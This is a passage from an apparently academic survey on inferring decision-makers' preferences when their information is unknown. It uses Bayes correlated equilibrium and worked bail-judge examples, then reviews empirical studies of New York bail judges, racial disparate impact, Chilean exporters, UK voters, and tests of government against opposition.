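The observer could assume something about the judge's information, for example that the judge knew only what was in each defendant's file, but the conclusions may then depend heavily on that assumption. Gualdani and Sinha (2020), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, ran simulations in which wrong assumptions about information could lead to estimated preferences far from the true ones. Alternatively, the observer can discard a possible preference only if no information could have made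 the agent's choices optimal under it.

### Covering every information structure

The state is whatever the agent is uncertain about that affects the utility of its actions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. The agent starts with a prior probability for each state. An information structure specifies how likely each signal is in each state. The agent sees a signal, updates its prior by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. A signal might reveal the state completely, reveal nothing about it, or be a case file that is informative about only some defendants.

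There are infinitely many information structures, so the observer can't try them one at a time. Gualdani and Sinha get around this with a concept from game theory, the Bayes correlated equilibrium. For a single agent with prior μ and utility u, it is a joint distribution π of actions and states that meets two conditions:

```
for every state ω:           sum over a of π(a, ω)  =  μ(ω)
for all actions a and a′:    sum over ω of π(a, ω) · [u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)]  ≥  0
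```

Under the first condition, each state occurs as often as the prior implies. The second condition, which economists in this field call obedience, is the optimality constraint from the bounds on treatments. In those bounds, the state was the pair of outcomes a patient would have under the two treatments.

A joint distribution meets these conditions if and only if it can arise from optimal choices under some information structure. *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) proves the general result for any number of players. With one agent, both directions of the proof are short.

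One half is the averaging argument that gave the constraint for treatments. If an action is best at every signal that leads the agent to choose it, it is also best on average over those signals.

Conversely, any π that meets the conditions can be produced by an information structure whose signals are the names of actions. In state ω, the agent gets the signal "a" with probability π(a, ω)/μ(ω). An agent that sees "a" and updates correctly assigns each state its probability under π conditional on action a. The optimality constraint then makes a the best choice, so the agent takes it, and the joint distribution of actions and states is π.

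Real agents usually know more than which action they are about to take. A judge may release one defendant because of a steady job and another because of a weak prosecution case. But an observer who records only actions and states sees the same data whether the judge had these two signals or a single signal, "release". The finite list of inequalities therefore loses no generality, and a computer can check it by linear programming.

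*Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) contains a simple example. A bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent, and a depositor can stay or run. Running has a utility of 0. Staying has a utility of −1 if the bank is insolvent and y if it is solvent, say 0.9. Let r_S and r_I be the probabilities that the depositor runs from a solvent and an insolvent bank. Staying must be worthwhile on average when the depositor stays, so

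0.5 × (1 − r_S) × 0.9 − 0.5 × (1 − r_I) ≥ 0

which simplifies to r_I ≥ 0.1 + 0.9 r_S. The constraint for running adds nothing to this. So whatever depositors know, they must run from at least 10% of insolvent banks. A regulator who wanted to prevent runs could get down to this limit by issuing a warning about one insolvent bank in ten and reassuring depositors about all the other banks, solvent or not. Depositors who got the reassurance would be exactly indifferent.

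Bergemann and Morris adapted this example from Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, who studied how a sender who chooses what someone learns can influence them, even though they update correctly. The sender and an observer who doesn't know the agent's information both want to know which outcomes some information structure could bring about. No regulator chooses the signals in the observer's case, which *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) calls the metaphorical interpretation of the sender's problem.

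The observer may know that the agent has some particular information, and perhaps more. Suppose each depositor also has a private tip about the bank that is correct 70% of the time. The constraints must now hold separately for depositors who got good news and those who got bad news, and the minimum r_I rises from 10% to 43% because those who got bad news are harder to reassure. Bergemann and Morris prove that, in general, the more information an agent is certain to have, the fewer outcomes are possible.

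### The judge's threshold

To apply this to the judge, suppose that releasing a defendant who then reoffends costs the judge K units of utility, and that detaining one who would not have reoffended costs 1 unit. Let a defendant's risk be the probability of reoffending if released, given everything the judge knows. With a risk of p, releasing the defendant has an expected cost of pK and detaining the defendant has an expected cost of 1 − p. The judge therefore releases a defendant when

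p ≤ t, where t = 1/(1 + K)

and the threshold t sums up the judge's preferences. If t is 0.2, then K is 4, and the judge considers a crime by a released defendant four times as bad as a needless detention.

Suppose the observer knows that t = 0.2 and that the judge releases 70% of defendants, and nothing else. Each released defendant has a risk between 0 and 0.2, and each detained defendant has a risk between 0.2 and 1. The average risk is therefore at least

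0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

and at most

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44

Any average between these limits is possible. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general theorem that includes this calculation as a special case, and also uses bail decisions as a motivating example. The limits apply to the average of the judge's own assessments, whether or not these are right. If they are right, 6% to 44% is also the range for the share of defendants who would actually reoffend.

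Now suppose that the observer knows the average risk but not the threshold. Perhaps the court once released everyone for a year, and 25% reoffended. The same calculation for a general t gives

0.3t ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.3 + 0.7t

The right-hand inequality always holds, and the left-hand one holds only if t is at most 0.83, so the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.83. A judge with a threshold of 0.83 would consider a crime only a fifth as bad as a needless detention, while a judge with a threshold of 0 would accept no risk.

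A single information structure can explain the whole range of thresholds. Suppose the judge can identify a group of harmless defendants, who make up 70% of the total, and knows only that 83% of the others would reoffend. A judge with any threshold between 0 and 0.83 would release the harmless group and detain everyone else.

Still, the release rate can conflict with the model. If t is 0.2 and the average risk is 0.25, a judge who follows the model can't release 95% of defendants. Even if all of the detained 5% were certain to reoffend, the released 95% would have an average risk of 0.20/0.95, or 21%, so some of them would have to be above the threshold. The highest release rate consistent with the model, whatever the judge knows, is 93.75%.

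### Adding records of reoffending

Suppose the observer also learns that 15% of the released defendants reoffended. Since the average risk for all defendants is 0.25, the average for the detained group must be

(0.25 − 0.7 × 0.15) / 0.3 = 0.48

If the judge's assessments are accurate, the optimality constraint for releasing requires t to be at least 0.15, and the constraint for detaining requires t to be at most 0.48. The judge therefore considers a crime between about 1.1 and 5.7 times as bad as a needless detention.

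The width of this range is the difference in risk between the two groups, so, oddly, badly informed judges reveal their preferences most precisely. If 24% of the released group reoffended, the detained group's risk would be 27%, and t would have to lie between the two. A judge who releases some defendants and detains others when their risks hardly differ must be close to indifferent. But if a judge released only people who would not reoffend and detained only people who would, t could have any value.

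The upper limit depends on the detained group's risk, which the observer could work out only by knowing the average risk for all defendants. Court records alone don't show what detained defendants would have done if released. If the observer knows that 15% of released defendants reoffended, but not the average risk, every detained defendant might have been certain to reoffend. Even an extremely lenient judge would have detained them, so the upper limit returns to 1.

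### Comparing groups of defendants

The observer can narrow the range by using a recorded characteristic, perhaps previous convictions, that changes a defendant's risk but not the judge's threshold. Suppose the figures of 0.15 and 0.48 describe defendants with no previous convictions. Among defendants with one conviction, suppose the risk is 0.30 for those the judge released and 0.60 for those the judge detained.

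For defendants with one conviction, t must lie between 0.30 and 0.60. If the judge uses the same threshold for everyone, t must also lie between 0.15 and 0.48, which leaves 0.30 to 0.48. The judge then considers a crime between 1.1 and 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention.

Now add defendants with two or more convictions, and suppose that half of those whom the judge released reoffended. For this group, t must be at least 0.50, which conflicts with the upper limit of 0.48 for defendants without convictions. No threshold fits, and no information structure can repair this, because the constraints already allow for all of them. The observer has to give up at least one of the assumptions:

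- The judge's beliefs may be inaccurate. For example, the judge may think that repeat offenders are less dangerous than they are.
- The judge may not choose optimally, and may release some people whose risk, by the judge's own reckoning, is too high.
- The threshold may differ between groups. A threshold of 0.50 for repeat offenders and 0.48 for everyone else would remove the conflict.

These records don't show which of the three is false. With a real sample, a conflict of two percentage points might also be due to chance. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj 2018) shows how to test the accuracy of beliefs directly with richer data that include outcomes and choices from many sets of options.

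Without information about the risks of detained defendants, the limits on t could not have conflicted. Each group would give only a lower limit, and a high enough t would satisfy all of them.

The comparison also requires the judge to know about the convictions. If the court hides them from the judge, the optimality constraint applies only to all defendants together. Suppose every defendant has either no convictions or at least two, and repeat offenders make up a tenth of those released. The overall reoffending rate among released defendants is then 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 18.5%, so the judge's threshold could be as low as 0.185. The judge would release too many repeat offenders, but only because the judge could not identify them. As with the depositors' tips, an observer who is sure the agent has a piece of information can impose more constraints.

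### When the observer sees only how often the agent takes each action

Checking whether a joint distribution is a Bayes correlated equilibrium requires data on actions and states together. An observer often has only the frequency of each action, such as the 70% release rate. Doval and colleagues work out which priors are consistent with these frequencies when the agent's utility function is known.

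Let ν(a) be the frequency of action a, and let B(a) be the set of beliefs under which a is optimal. For the judge, B(release) contains all risks from 0 to t, and B(detain) contains all risks from t to 1. Some information structure explains the frequencies if and only if the observer can pick one belief from B(a) for each action a such that the average of these beliefs, weighted by ν(a), equals the prior.

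Checking every possible selection of beliefs would take forever, but there is a shortcut. Give each state a number p(ω), and write p·m for the average of these numbers under belief m. If the prior μ is possible, then

sum over a of ν(a) · [maximum of p·m over beliefs m in B(a)] ≥ p·μ

because the left side makes each belief as favourable as it can be. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every choice of p, the prior is possible.

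Theorem 1, the main result of Doval and colleagues, shows that the observer needs to check only finitely many choices of p. It assumes that the agent never takes an action that would be wrong under every belief. The possible priors then form a region with finitely many flat sides, and one inequality per side is enough to describe it. The utility function and the set of actions the agent takes determine which choices of p the observer has to check. The frequencies of the actions determine only how far out each side lies.

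With two states, the region is an interval. Setting p to 1 for reoffending and 0 for not reoffending gives the judge's upper limit of 0.7t + 0.3. Setting p to −1 and 0 gives the lower limit of 0.3t.

For an example with three states, suppose a disease has three strains and each of three drugs cures only one of them. A doctor who wants to cure patients uses the three drugs equally often. The doctor uses a drug only when its strain is at least as likely as either of the others, so that strain must then have a probability of at least 1/3. Each drug accounts for a third of prescriptions, so the doctor's prior must give each strain a probability of at least 1/9. Doval and colleagues also find that the prior probabilities of any two strains can differ by at most 1/2. Any prior that meets both conditions is consistent with the doctor's choices.

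In general, with up to three states, checking the lowest possible probability of each state and the average difference in utility between each pair of actions is enough. With four states, these checks can be insufficient. Doval and colleagues give an example with two actions where the region has seven sides and the checks identify only six. They also provide explicit formulas for several types of utility function, one of which covers every choice between two actions.

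Doval and colleagues take the utility function as given for two reasons. First, if the observer could choose both the prior and the utilities freely, some combination would make the agent indifferent among all the actions it takes, as in the trivial explanations of the last section. Second, researchers usually describe the prior and the utility function with a few adjustable parameters each, then search for combinations that fit the observed choices. Theorem 1 gives every prior that fits those choices under a given utility function, so researchers need parameters only for the utility function.

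For the judge, this means repeating the calculation for every t:

| Threshold t | Lowest average risk | Highest average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

An observer who knows neither the threshold nor the average risk can rule out some pairs of values. For example, a threshold of 0.8 and an average risk of 0.1 can't both be right, because a judge that tolerant would have released at least 87.5% of such a low-risk population. But the observer can't narrow down either value on its own, because every threshold is possible at some average risk and vice versa.

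### Predicting choices in a new decision problem

Suppose the observer has learned that the judge's threshold is 0.2, and knows the risks of the released and detained groups, 0.15 and 0.48. A new law then makes the judge regard needless detention as worse than before, and the threshold rises to 0.3. How many defendants will the judge release?

The answer depends on details of the judge's information that aren't in the records. The new law would change nothing if the judge assessed every detained defendant at 48%, but if the judge assessed many of them at just under 30%, those defendants would go free.

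Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022), in *Counterfactuals with Latent Information*, solve problems like this without identifying the information structure. They imagine that the agent faces the old and new decision problems at once, with the same information, and that its utility is the sum of the utilities from the two. They call this the linked problem, and each action in it is a pair of actions, one from the old problem and one from the new.

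By their Theorem 2, a joint distribution of new actions and states is a possible prediction if and only if some Bayes correlated equilibrium of the linked problem contains it and matches the data from the old problem. The reasoning is the same as for a single problem, except that each signal now specifies a pair of actions. The old and new actions must each be optimal on average over the cases in which the agent takes that pair. These conditions are all linear, so a computer can find the highest and lowest value of anything the observer wants to predict.

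For the new law, the linked problem divides the defendants into three groups. Some have a risk of at most 0.2, and the judge releases them under either threshold. Some have a risk between 0.2 and 0.3, and only the new law frees them. The judge detains the rest under either threshold. Let q be the share of all defendants whom the new law frees. To make q as large as possible, put their risk at 0.3 and the risk of those who stay in detention at 1. The 30% of defendants whom the judge used to detain must still have an average risk of 0.48, so

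0.3q + (0.3 − q) = 0.145

which gives q = 0.22. The release rate will therefore be between 70% and 92%.

If the threshold falls to 0.1 instead, only the released defendants with a risk of at most 0.1 will still be released. The released defendants' risks are between 0 and 0.2 and average 0.15, so at most half of them can have a risk that low, and the release rate will be between 0 and 35%.

The observer must know the old threshold to make these predictions. Knowing only that it rose by 0.1 is not enough, because it might have risen from 0.4 to 0.5, and then a judge who had assessed every detained defendant at 48% would release everybody.

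Missing outcomes matter only for predicting what a more lenient judge would do. A judge who becomes stricter will detain everyone they detained before, so predictions for a lower threshold don't depend on the risks of the detained group. For a higher threshold, an observer who lacks those risks can't rule out a release rate of 100%. Bergemann and colleagues find the same pattern in their own example, where a worker decides whether to take a job and the observer sees potential earnings only for people who took it. The missing earnings widen the range of predictions only for a more attractive job.

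In the version of this example with complete records, the job is worth 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the worker makes the right choice 75% of the time. The worker might know the job's value half the time and flip a coin otherwise, or might always see a signal that is 75% accurate. Suppose the job becomes worth 0.5 more, whether it is good or bad. The worker who sometimes knows the value gets an expected utility of 0.625, because they always take the job when they know nothing and still avoid it when they know it is bad. The worker with the noisy signal gets 0.5. Bergemann and colleagues prove that these are the highest and lowest expected utilities possible given the original choices.

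Doval and colleagues use the linked problem to combine several decisions that the observer has actually seen. Suppose the judge, with a threshold of 0.2 for release, also decides whether to assign each defendant a social worker, which the judge considers worthwhile above a risk of 0.1. The judge releases 40% of defendants without a social worker, releases 30% with one, and detains 30%, all with one. The average risk is then between

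0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09

and

0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.40

compared with 0.06 to 0.44 when the observer sees only the releases. The additional decision can also expose a mistake. If the judge detained anyone without assigning a social worker, the two choices would imply a risk above 0.2 and below 0.1.

### If the agent's information changes too

This assumes that the agent has the same information in both problems. That may be wrong when the stakes change, since a judge who starts to worry more about needless detention may read the files more carefully. Bergemann and colleagues regard fixed information as a natural starting point, and show how to relax this assumption by changing the optimality constraints. If the agent may learn more but never less, the old action has to be optimal only on average across the cases where the agent took it, while the new action must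 still be optimal for each pair of old and new actions. If the information may change in any way, each action has to be optimal only within its own problem, and the old choices matter only for what they and the recorded outcomes imply about the prior.

The table applies these variations to the judge and gives the possible release rates.

| The judge's information | Risks the observer knows | Threshold falls to 0.1 | Threshold rises to 0.3 |
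|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Released and detained | 0–35% | 70–92% |
| Stays the same | Released only | 0–35% | 70–100% |
| May improve | Released and detained | 0–83% | 35–92% |
| May change in any way | Released and detained | 0–83% | 17–100% |

If the judge's information can improve, a judge who becomes stricter may release more people, because better evidence may clear most defendants. Likewise, a judge who becomes more lenient may release only 35%, after discovering that half the people who used to seem safe are not. Without limits on how the information may change, the observer can't tell whether the new law will raise or lower the release rate.

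## What studies of judges, exporters and voters could infer

Bail judges in New York City are real examples of the judge with the unknown threshold. After an arrest, they decide, usually within minutes, whether the defendant goes free until trial. By law, they must consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. The records list charges, criminal history and demographic details, but not what the judge noticed in the courtroom. They also can't show whether detained defendants would have appeared if released.

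Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, tests whether such a judge's decisions could be optimal under any permitted preferences and any private information, if the judge's beliefs about risk are accurate. For at least 20% of the judges tested, the decisions could not be optimal. Rambachan's 2022 working paper of the same title describes the method in detail.

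### Testing New York's judges

The data start with all 1,460,462 arrests in the city between November 2008 and November 2013. Excluding cases without a release decision and some others leaves 569,256 cases and 265 judges. Judges released 72% of these defendants. Rambachan tests the 25 judges with the most cases, who heard at least 5,000 each and 243,118 in total.

As with the hypothetical judge, the failure rate of a released group is a lower limit on the threshold, and that of a detained group is an upper limit. Rambachan proves that a judge's decisions fit the model if and only if these limits never conflict among defendants who are alike in everything that may affect the judge's preferences. The limits can conflict only if two conditions hold:

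- Some recorded characteristics must affect the judge's beliefs about risk but not the judge's preferences. If preferences could depend on everything in the file, each kind of defendant could have its own threshold. A conflict would then require the detained defendants of some kind to be less risky than the released ones of the same kind.
- Something must limit how risky the detained defendants are, as the known average risk did for the hypothetical judge.

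For the first condition, Rambachan tries four assumptions about what can affect preferences: nothing, race, race and age, or race and whether the charge is a felony. Everything else, such as a history of missed hearings or the judge's private information, can change only the judge's estimate of the risk.

For the second, Rambachan uses the court calendar. Judges rotate through shifts, so those who work in the same courtroom at similar times get similar defendants. We can therefore learn something about the people strict judges detain from those lenient judges release.

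Suppose lenient judges release 90% of low-risk defendants, and 9% of all low-risk defendants are released and fail to appear. The detained 10% might all have failed to appear if released, so the failure rate for the whole low-risk group is at most 19%. A stricter judge with the same mix of defendants releases 70%, and 7% of the total are released and fail to appear. Detained defendants who would have failed to appear are therefore at most 12% of the total. The judge detains 30% of the total, so the failure rate among the detained would be at most 12/30, or 40%.

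Now suppose that 45% of the high-risk defendants whom the strict judge releases fail to appear. The judge's threshold must be at least 0.45 to explain these releases, and at most 0.40 to explain the detention of low-risk defendants. No threshold satisfies both conditions, so releasing more of the low-risk group and fewer of the high-risk group would have been better, whatever the judge can see in the courtroom. The argument requires only that judges get comparable defendants, even if they disagree about who is dangerous or are not equally perceptive.

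There are too many kinds of defendant to compare directly, since even with every characteristic reduced to a yes or no, the sample contains 134,062 combinations, with about four cases each. Rambachan therefore trains a statistical model on defendants whom other judges released, and sorts each judge's cases into ten bands of predicted risk. The model is only moderately accurate. Given one released defendant who failed to appear and one who appeared, it assigns a higher risk to the one who failed to appear about 69% of the time. Grouping cases this way can't create conflicts, though it can hide them.

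The test then compares released defendants in the five riskiest bands with detained defendants in the five safest. These are the shares of the 25 judges whose decisions conflict with the model:

| What may affect preferences | Each judge tested separately | Corrected for testing 25 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

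The correction keeps the chance of even one false rejection at 5%. The headline figure of 20% is the lowest in the last column and amounts to five judges. Rambachan describes it as a share of New York City's judges, but the test doesn't cover the other 240, who may be better or worse.

Rambachan also checks whether lenient and strict judges had similar defendants, as random assignment should ensure. They did in the whole sample and in every subgroup except young Black defendants. The differences in that subgroup are small, but most of the largest conflicts involve Black defendants.

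### How the judges go wrong

To find out what might be wrong with the judges' beliefs, Rambachan drops the assumption that they are accurate and assumes only that preferences stay fixed across the risk bands. Any apparent change in the threshold must then come from beliefs. In the example, the threshold seems to be at least 0.45 for high-risk defendants and at most 0.40 for low-risk ones. Converting these to odds gives

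(0.55/0.45) / (0.60/0.40) = 0.81

The judge therefore perceives the ratio of the two groups' odds of failing to appear as at most 81% of its true value. The judge knows one group is riskier but underestimates the difference.

For the judges who failed the test, the estimates that were informative all pointed this way between the lowest and highest risk bands. The largest conflicts all involved the two safest or the two riskiest bands. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, report no conflicts when they test only the middle bands. They also estimate how many decisions are affected. If race and age may affect preferences, an analyst would have to set aside about 31% of the median failing judge's cases before the rest fitted the model. The range across judges is 6% to 42%. (These figures cover the judges who failed the uncorrected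 test.)

Rambachan also compares the judges with a statistical release rule, scoring each by the worst results compatible with the data. Using the rule only for the safest and riskiest defendants never did worse than the failing judges, and raised the score by up to 20%. Replacing these judges completely lowered the score by up to 25% under some assumptions about how bad an unnecessary detention is, possibly because the judges have useful private information about defendants in the middle risk bands.

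### What a failed test can mean

As with the hypothetical judge, a conflict may mean only that the threshold varies in a way the analyst has ruled out.

Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the judge may learn about in court but which the records omit. Suppose a judge is reluctant to jail people who care for young children, and carers miss more hearings because they can't find a babysitter. The judge will accept a higher risk when releasing carers than when releasing other defendants. If carers are common in the high-risk bands, the judge will seem to underestimate the risk there, even though the judge knows it exactly and has decided to accept it. Trying several lists of characteristics doesn't help, because none of them can include family circumstances.

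Judges might care about crimes as well as missed hearings, so Rambachan and Ludwig repeat the test with other outcomes. When the outcome is any misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest, at least 64% of the 25 judges fail the test. When judges may weigh missed hearings, non-violent crimes and violent crimes separately, at least 20% fail. Caring about crime therefore doesn't account for all the failures, but a judge with some other aim could still fail.

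The test also doesn't identify why a belief is mistaken. Judges who ignore parts of the file would look the same as judges who deliberately discount extreme cases. Passing the test doesn't show that beliefs are accurate, because the limits on detained defendants' risk may be too loose to expose a mistake. And the data predate 2019 reforms that changed when New York's judges can set bail.

### Outcome tests for bias

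A related question is whether judges treat racial groups differently. The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at outcomes. If a judge applies the same threshold to two groups, the riskiest defendants the judge is willing to release should fail equally often in both. If they fail less often in one group, the judge is holding that group to a stricter standard.

The test has to use these marginal defendants because the average over all released defendants can be misleading. Suppose a judge releases anyone with a risk of failure of up to 40%. Of the released defendants in group A, 80% have a risk of 10% and the rest have a risk of 35%. In group B the proportions are reversed. The average failure rate is then 15% in group A and 30% in group B, so the judge seems to favour group B, even though the judge applies the same threshold to both groups.

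Comparing average failure rates can even make a judge who is stricter with one group look more lenient toward it. Suppose the judge lowers the threshold for group B to 30% and so detains everyone in it with a risk of 35%. If 20% of those still released have a 10% risk and 80% have a 25% risk, their average failure rate is 22%. The released members of group B still fail more often than those of group A, even though the judge is now stricter with group B.

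An analyst who doesn't see everything the judge sees can't easily compare defendants with equal risks, so researchers estimate the marginal failure rate from differences between judges. Suppose one judge releases 70% of defendants, and 14% of all that judge's defendants go free and fail to appear. For a more lenient judge with similar defendants, the figures are 80% and 18%. If the lenient judge releases everyone the stricter judge would release, the extra 10% have a failure rate of 4/10, or 40%. But that condition may not hold, because judges can disagree about who is risky.

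### How much of the racial gap is disparate impact?

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) compares the release rates of white and Black defendants who have the same potential for misconduct (failing to appear or being arrested again). This comparison does not rely on marginal defendants. The authors call any difference in release rates disparate impact, after the legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever its intent.

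Their sample, from the same city and period, contains 595,186 cases and 268 judges. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Among those released, the misconduct rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Someone who relied on average outcomes might conclude that judges favour Black defendants.

Nobody knows which detained defendants would have committed misconduct, but Arnold and colleagues show that this isn't necessary. They need only the average misconduct risk μ of everyone in each racial group, whether released or detained. For each group,

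```
release rate of people who would not commit misconduct
    = P(released, no misconduct) / (1 − μ)

release rate of people who would commit misconduct
    = P(released, misconduct) / μ
```

The table applies these formulas to the overall figures in the paper, without its adjustments for court and time.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Released, misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
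| Estimated average risk μ | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Release rate of people who would not commit misconduct | 86.1% | 82.3% |
| Release rate of people who would | 59.0% | 53.0% |

The gaps in the last two rows are 3.8 and 6.0 points. About 39% of all defendants would commit misconduct, so the weighted average gap is 0.61 × 3.8 + 0.39 × 6.0, or about 4.7 of the original 7.2 points. After adjusting for court and time, Arnold and colleagues attribute 4.2 of 6.8 points to disparate impact. That is 62%, which they round to two-thirds. The rest reflects the difference in average risk.

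The estimate depends on μ, which the records don't contain. To estimate μ, Arnold and colleagues plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released, and extend the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. The figures above come from fitting a flexible curve. Fitting a straight line instead gives risks of 33.8% and 40.0%, and raises the share due to disparate impact to 79%.

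A wrong curve could account for all of the estimated disparate impact only if the error were large. If the white risk is 34.6%, the Black risk would have to be 51.6% for there to be no disparate impact, a gap almost twice as large as the estimated one. Arnold and colleagues also calculate bounds without extending any curve. Judges who release about 80% of defendants give bounds of 2 and 9 points on disparate impact, and those who release about 90% give bounds of 4 and 7. So the finding that there is some disparate impact is more secure than the figure of two-thirds.

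An observer can infer little from disparate impact about what judges want or believe. A judge with accurate beliefs and the same threshold for everyone can cause it, for example by relying on criminal records that are longer for Black defendants because the police arrest them more readily. To separate the causes, Arnold and colleagues add a model of judges' preferences and skill. They find evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, which means using accurate information about risk in a way that disadvantages a group.

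### The objection from other motives

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, object to using outcome tests to detect racial bias when judges may have motives that the analyst doesn't see. An unbiased judge with such motives has no reason to equalise the marginal failure rates of two racial groups.

Suppose a judge who is lenient with carers releases them with a risk of up to 50% and releases others with a risk of up to 30%, regardless of race. If 20% of the marginal defendants in one racial group are carers, the group's marginal defendants have an average risk of 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 34%. If half of the marginal defendants in another group are carers, their average risk is 40%. An outcome test would show a bias of 6 points in favour of the second group, although the judge ignores race.

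The test would work if hidden factors influenced the judge's decisions only through the risk of misconduct. Rambachan makes a similar assumption, and both assumptions fail when judges respond to family circumstances.

According to Arnold and colleagues, Canay and colleagues suggest measuring racial bias by comparing marginal defendants of different races whose other characteristics are all the same. Arnold and colleagues reply that this comparison may help explain disparate impact but is unsuitable for measuring it, because some of the effect may come through those other characteristics. When they adjust for criminal history and type of crime, their estimate falls from 4.2 to 3.5 points.

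Both sides can be right, since they are measuring different things. Leniency towards carers would count as disparate impact if it led to different release rates for equally risky white and Black defendants, but it would not be racial bias. The objection therefore does little to weaken the 62% as a measure of effects. It is a bigger problem for the next step, where Arnold and colleagues use a model to attribute part of the effect to racial preferences.

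### What exporters know

Firms deciding whether to export pose a similar problem. An analyst sees which firms exported and what they earned, but not what they expected to earn or all of their costs. Dickstein and Morales (2018), in *What Do Exporters Know?*, studied this with data on Chilean manufacturers. Their method depends on distinguishing costs that the firm knows but the analyst doesn't from errors in the firm's forecast.

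Suppose first that exporting has a fixed cost of 50 for every firm. Half the firms forecast export profits of 60 before this cost, and the other half forecast 40. Actual profits are equally likely to be 20 above or 20 below the forecast. The firms that forecast 60 choose to export, and they earn 80 or 40 before the fixed cost.

An analyst who assumes that firms foresaw their profits has to explain why some exported to earn 40 while others passed up 60. The only explanation is that costs vary widely, from below 40 for some firms to above 60 for others. But an analyst who allows for forecast errors can take averages. Exporters earned 60 on average, so the cost is at most 60. The other firms would have earned 40 on average, so it is at least 40. (The analyst has to estimate what those firms would have earned.)

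Now suppose that every firm would earn exactly 50 and knows it, but the cost is 40 for half the firms and 70 for the rest. Only the first half export. The same reasoning implies that the cost is at most 50 and at least 50, but no firm has a cost of 50, and the average is 55. The calculation fails because the firms with low costs chose to export, so costs hidden from the observer don't average out among exporters. Forecast errors do, because a firm can't base its decision on an error it doesn't know about.

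Dickstein and Morales allow for both. They assume a shape for the distribution of the hidden costs and derive inequalities that require the analyst to list only some of the things a firm knows. The analyst can also use the inequalities to test the list. If firms know a listed variable, their forecast errors should average zero at every value of it. If the errors don't average zero, the inequalities can conflict. Dickstein and Morales found that larger firms know more about foreign markets, even if they have never exported. They also found that assuming perfect foresight leads to higher estimates of the fixed cost of exporting.

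### What voters know

Gualdani and Sinha apply Bayes correlated equilibrium to voters in the United Kingdom's June 2017 general election, using the British Election Study's post-election face-to-face survey. In their model, voters prefer parties close to them on a few prominent issues, but also care about the quality of the candidates and the parties' positions on more obscure issues. Voters know how close each party is to them on the prominent issues, but may have any amount of information about the rest, from none to complete.

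As a simplified example, suppose a group of voters is closer to party A than to party B on the prominent issues, and this is worth w to each of them. Party B's advantage on everything else is spread evenly from −1 to 1 across voters, and 40% of the group vote for B.

If voters know B's advantage exactly, they vote for B when it exceeds w. This is true of 40% of voters only if w is 0.2. If voters know nothing about the advantage, they all expect it to be zero, so they can split between the parties only if w is 0. But if the observer doesn't know what information voters have, w could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6. For example, if voters learn only whether B's advantage is in the top 40% of its range, those who learn that it is expect an advantage of 0.6 and the others expect −0.4. The first group then votes for B and the second for A at any w between those values. Since w could be negative or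 positive, the observer can't even tell whether these voters care about the prominent issues in the expected direction.

Data on voters with stronger reasons to prefer A can narrow the range. If A's lead on the prominent issues is four times as large in another group, and 10% of that group vote for B, then by the same calculation 4w is between −0.1 and 0.9. So w is between −0.025 and 0.225, assuming both groups value closeness equally.

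Gualdani and Sinha use the real data to compare their bounds with the estimates they get by assuming that voters are either fully informed or fully uninformed about the less prominent matters. Several conclusions about preferences from these assumptions are no longer clear when voters may have any information. Most of the results, including predictions of how votes would change if the parties changed their positions, come from the assumptions about information.

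Gualdani and Sinha also simulate an election in which voters know everything relevant. Fewer people abstain, and the Conservatives and Labour, the two largest parties, lose support. These results depend on the rest of the model, including the assumption that voters choose between parties by comparing their positions.

### Testing a decision-maker against an adviser

None of these studies shows how an observer could compare the knowledge of a decision maker with that of someone who only gives advice. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) considers a government that repeatedly chooses among policies while an opposition recommends alternatives. The public sees both choices and the results of the government's policy, but never learns how the opposition's would have turned out. Babichenko assumes that one of the two knows everything the other knows and more, and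 asks whether the public can work out which.

If the government and the opposition each simply choose the policy they think is best, the records can't show which of them is better informed. Suppose that when they disagree, the government's policy succeeds half the time. The opposition's policy would have succeeded at most half the time if the government is better informed, and at least half the time if the opposition is. No one observes the opposition's policy being tried, so the records are consistent with either possibility.

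The public can better tell which side knows more when the two sides care only about winning the comparison. Babichenko studies scoring tests, which score each round based on the two choices and the observed result, and pick a winner by the average score. Such a test works like a game between the government and the opposition, in which knowing more can be an advantage. When both choose at the same time, some scoring test identifies the better-informed side in the long run, even if the policies on offer keep changing.

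No scoring test works in general when one side chooses after seeing the other's choice. The timing matters because the side that moves second can learn from the first side's choice as well as react to it. Babichenko notes that this is the more natural case in politics, where oppositions usually respond to what governments have decided.

The order in which the adviser and the decision-maker speak can matter too. If the only decision is whether to accept a risky project or stick with a safe option, a scoring test can identify the better-informed side when the adviser speaks first, but not when the decision-maker does. A board that wants to know whether its chief executive or a critic is better informed should therefore get the critic's recommendation before the executive decides.

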